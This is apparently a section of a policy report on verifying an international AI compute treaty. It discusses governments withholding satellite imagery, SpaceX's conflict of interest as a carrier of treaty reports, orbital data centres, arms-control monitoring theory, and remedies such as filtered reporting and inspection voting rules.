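Starlink's use in Ukraine shows how much control a private owner can have over a satellite network. In 2022 Elon Musk refused an urgent request to switch on Starlink near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, later saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown over parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. The US government also has influence, and according to The Straits Times it has been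 asking Musk for years to alter the service in Ukraine.

A government can also withhold images that it has paid for. In March 2025, while it was pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the United States suspended Ukraine's access to an online service carrying commercial satellite images. Many of the images came from Maxar, an American company now called Vantor, whose largest customer was the US government. The US government, not Maxar, made the decision, and it restored access within about a week.

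The restrictions of 2026 were much broader. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the American company Planet Labs delayed its images of the region by 96 hours and then by 14 days, according to Siasat's *Planet Labs indefinitely withholds Iran war imagery after US request*. In early April it began withholding them indefinitely, including those taken since 9 March. Dawn's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* reports that, according to Planet, the US government had asked all satellite image providers to do the same.

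Planet called its decision voluntary and offered to release some images case by case, according to TheWrap's *Satellite Company Halts Distribution of Images That Help Press Cover Iran War*. But the decision may not have been very voluntary, because the government that made the request is one of Planet's largest customers and also licenses its satellites. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit, said in *'It probably will start a precedent'* that the restriction appeared to be the first to cover such a large region. She thought it would affect public understanding of the war more than the fighting.

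The restricted area covered the Gulf states, including the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna was building its data centre at Ajman. An analyst who relied on Planet would have lost sight of this civilian building site because of a war elsewhere in the region. Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But in November the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold sharp images of conflict zones, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026). Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported later that month that companies were withholding images at the US government's request.

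A 14-day delay in releasing satellite images would do little harm when a data centre takes a year or more to build, but an indefinite delay could hide construction in the months before the roof goes on. A treaty could allow short delays for military reasons, but it would need to set a fixed limit that both the satellite operator and its government accept.

### SpaceX's conflict of interest

SpaceX runs Starlink, the largest satellite network. Since buying xAI in February 2026, it has also developed AI models and owned the Colossus data centres. If Starlink carried chip reports or operating licences for a treaty, SpaceX would be handling messages from its competitors and from its own sites. There is no public evidence that it has used Starlink to gain an advantage in AI, but a treaty shouldn't depend on SpaceX choosing not to.

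Signatures would stop SpaceX from altering a report, and encryption would stop it from reading one, but it could still estimate the number of chips at a site from the report's size. If each chip sends 300 bytes a day, a 30-megabyte message suggests 100,000 chips, and a jump to 60 megabytes suggests that a rival has doubled its capacity. Sites could prevent this by padding every daily message to the same size, such as 300 megabytes, which would take 24 seconds to send at 100 Mbit/s.

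Neither measure would stop SpaceX from delaying a competitor's messages. The competitor could also send them by fibre, but switching to another satellite operator might offer less independence from SpaceX than it seems. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, notes that OneWeb and Amazon Leo both rely on SpaceX to launch satellites. AI companies are also becoming SpaceX's customers. Anthropic rents all of the older Colossus site and has expressed interest in SpaceX's orbital data centres, and Google has been in talks about them.

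Those plans give SpaceX a further stake in the rules. A treaty that limited data centres on the ground but not those in orbit would give a large advantage to the company best placed to launch them. *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (LaRivee and Petit, 2026) calls for a review of whether SpaceX could become a monopoly that American defence depends on. It also reports that Gulf investors bought $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's stock market listing, though it acknowledges that this doesn't by itself give them control.

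### What if the computing moves into orbit?

A system of inspectors, utility records and rooftop cameras would gather little evidence about AI chips in space. Orbital data centres are still at an early stage. The startup Starcloud trained a language model on a satellite in late 2025, and another American company, Axiom Space, launched its first data centre nodes in January 2026. LaRivee and Petit estimate that data centres cost seven to ten times as much to build and run in orbit as on the ground, though they think SpaceX could cut the extra cost by more than half. Cooling is another obstacle, because a satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Tokos cites a calculation that one orbital data centre would need 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 square metres) of radiators.

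Starcloud plans 88,000 satellites with a combined power of 20 gigawatts, according to Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy. Each would have about 227 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 190 H100-equivalents at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Google's Omaha site. That is about 12 times as many as the draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, and one satellite could reach the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about five months.

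Orbital data centres would be easier to find than hidden ones on the ground, since launches are conspicuous and telescopes can track satellites. A satellite's solar panels would also limit its power. At 25% efficiency, 227 kilowatts requires about 670 square metres of panels, so a verifier could estimate the maximum computing power from the panel area, much as analysts use cooling towers to make estimates for data centres on the ground. But nobody could visit after launch to check which chips were on board or what they were computing.

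Leicht's main concern is whether governments could control the satellites. A government can cut the power to a building or send in troops, but if a company ignored a court order to stop its satellites, the government might only be able to shoot them down or hope the company changed its mind. He therefore wants a remote shutdown system in place before companies launch enough chips to be dangerous. Whoever ran that system would have great power, so he wants governments to decide in advance who that will be.

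Moving chips into orbit would also reduce the number of governments with authority over them. A data centre on the ground has a host country, which controls the land, electricity and police. In orbit, authority would shift towards the country that launched and registered the satellite. In the United States, the agencies that license rockets and radio frequencies would hold that authority. Khotcholava (2026), in *The sovereignty question of orbital data centres*, warns that developing countries could lose control over their data. Few of them have launch sites, so they could lose influence over an AI treaty too.

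### How transparency can expose a state to attack

States rarely agree to limit arms, even though doing so could save them a great deal of money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is monitoring. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack it.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the watcher relies only on what it can learn without the first state's cooperation, a deal can work only if:

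δ × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

The left side is the most a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. S is the value of avoiding an arms race or war, and G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than it would be without a deal. λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one period, τ is the chance that the watcher detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, k is the attempt's cost, and δ discounts future gains.

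Suppose S is 1, k is 0.05, λ is 10% and δ is 0.9. The watcher then needs at least a 16% chance of detecting an attempt if G is 3, and at least 72% if G is 8. A satellite that catches half of all attempts would be enough for the deal where G is 3 but not the one where G is 8.

To make the second deal work, the state that might cheat could admit inspectors, which would raise τ. But if inspectors also learned where that state's defences were weak, the monitoring state might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal. No deal is possible if every level of access is either too little to catch cheating or too much to be safe.

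Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the 1991 Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses. The most successful limits of that period covered large warships, which spies could count without agreed inspections. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help, and agreed to inspections only in the rare cases where they seemed to pose little danger. These cases support the theory, though other disputes also hindered agreement.

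*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) points out that states already photograph each other's bases by satellite, so using the same pictures to check a treaty creates no new danger. This argument is strong for a treaty between the United States and China, but weaker for an international body that shares images with all its members, many of which would be seeing the sites in detail for the first time.

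Iran has reportedly used such images to watch American bases. According to Business Today, leaked Iranian military documents indicate that the Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese-built satellite, TEE-01B, in September 2024 and used it to monitor sites including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The reported images were taken before and after Iranian attacks in March 2026. In May the United States imposed sanctions on Chang Guang, which runs the Chinese satellite network that TEE-01B originally belonged to, accusing it of supplying images that enabled Iranian strikes. The evidence is considerable, but China says that reports linking its commercial satellites to the strikes are untrue.

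Chang Guang had also trained an AI model to identify aircraft, warships and military sites in satellite images, though it is unclear whether anyone used it on images of the March attacks. The training took only 16 Nvidia A800s, which are weaker than H100s, so even the draft treaty's strict limit on unmonitored chips would have allowed it.

American images serve the same purpose. Vantor says Ukrainian troops can receive its pictures on phones and tablets about 15 minutes after a satellite takes them, according to 24tv.ua's *Спутниковая разведка за 15 минут*. Participants in some tests reported that the time between finding a target and hitting it fell by 90%.

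Data centres have also been attacked. In March 2026, drone strikes damaged Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may give such sites more attention as AI infrastructure grows. A verifier estimates a site's power by counting transformers in satellite images, and an attacker could use the same images to choose which transformers to hit. With a treaty's list of declared sites, the attacker would not have to search for them.

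### Why better analysis can make agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to a possible agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare any training run above a set amount of computing, and a jointly governed secretariat would compare reports from chips with inventories and other evidence. The aim would be to warn each country about the other's progress rather than to cap it.

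Daley thinks the reports could reveal far more than whether a run was over the limit. A pattern of chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. Even brief reports, combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, might reveal when a laboratory was about to finish a model. Better AI would make such inferences easier, including from reports that a rival had stored years earlier.

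Better analysis could make agreement harder. The monitored state might respond by releasing less information, which would leave more doubt about whether it was complying. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand closer monitoring, which would increase the fear of spying.

The agreement might also appeal to only one side. Daley accepts that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give its rival warning. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, G would be very large, and satellites that miss a thousand-chip site would fall well short of the required detection rate.

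### Possible remedies

Using sources from several countries would make it harder for one government to blind the verifier. Several American companies would not be enough, because Washington could ask them all to withhold images at once. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how journalists at The Washington Post used 128 images published by Iranian media to assess damage at American bases during the 2026 war. Iran had reason to choose its pictures selectively, but the journalists checked 109 of them independently against images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. They found damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites.

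Access to raw data could depend on its level of detail. All members might get 10-metre images, which would show a new building without helping an attacker much. Only the accuser, the accused and a small technical panel would get the sharper images used to support an accusation. Somebody could leak those images, so the American objection of 1979 still applies, but a panel of 20 people is easier to police than 190 governments.

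The network could report only whether a site complies. Under what Daley calls "filterability", the system should separate that answer from all other information and let the monitored state check what left the site. He accepts that nobody knows whether this can work against a determined state.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal confidential details if the verifier can choose the questions. Suppose a site has up to a million chips, and the verifier can pick any number and ask whether the site has more chips than that. By halving the range each time, the verifier could find the exact count in 20 questions. The parties should therefore fix the threshold in advance and limit how often anyone can ask.

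Uppsala University (2026) compared arms-control agreements and found only a partial link between how dangerous a weapon is and how strictly states verify limits on it. It concluded that less intrusive monitoring is the most feasible kind for AI.

When reports and images disagree, inspectors need access to the site, and whether they get it can depend heavily on the voting rule. Under the test-ban treaty, 30 of the 51 members of the executive council would have to approve an inspection, so 22 could prevent one by voting against it or abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection that one state demands of another goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council, or 31 states, vote to stop it. The second rule suits AI better, because the operator of a suspect site could move its chips while the council debated. But no state has ever demanded such an inspection, so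 a strong right to inspect may go unused.

Finally, an accused state needs somewhere to appeal, as France proposed in 1978. Shutting down chips by mistake could be expensive. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, shutting down 100,000 H100s for a 30-day appeal would cost their owner $144 million. A treaty could let the chips keep running under close inspection until the panel ruled, unless there was strong evidence of immediate danger. It should also say who pays if the accusation is wrong. If several states hold shares of the licensing key, none of them could impose the shutdown alone, and they could split the cost of a mistake.
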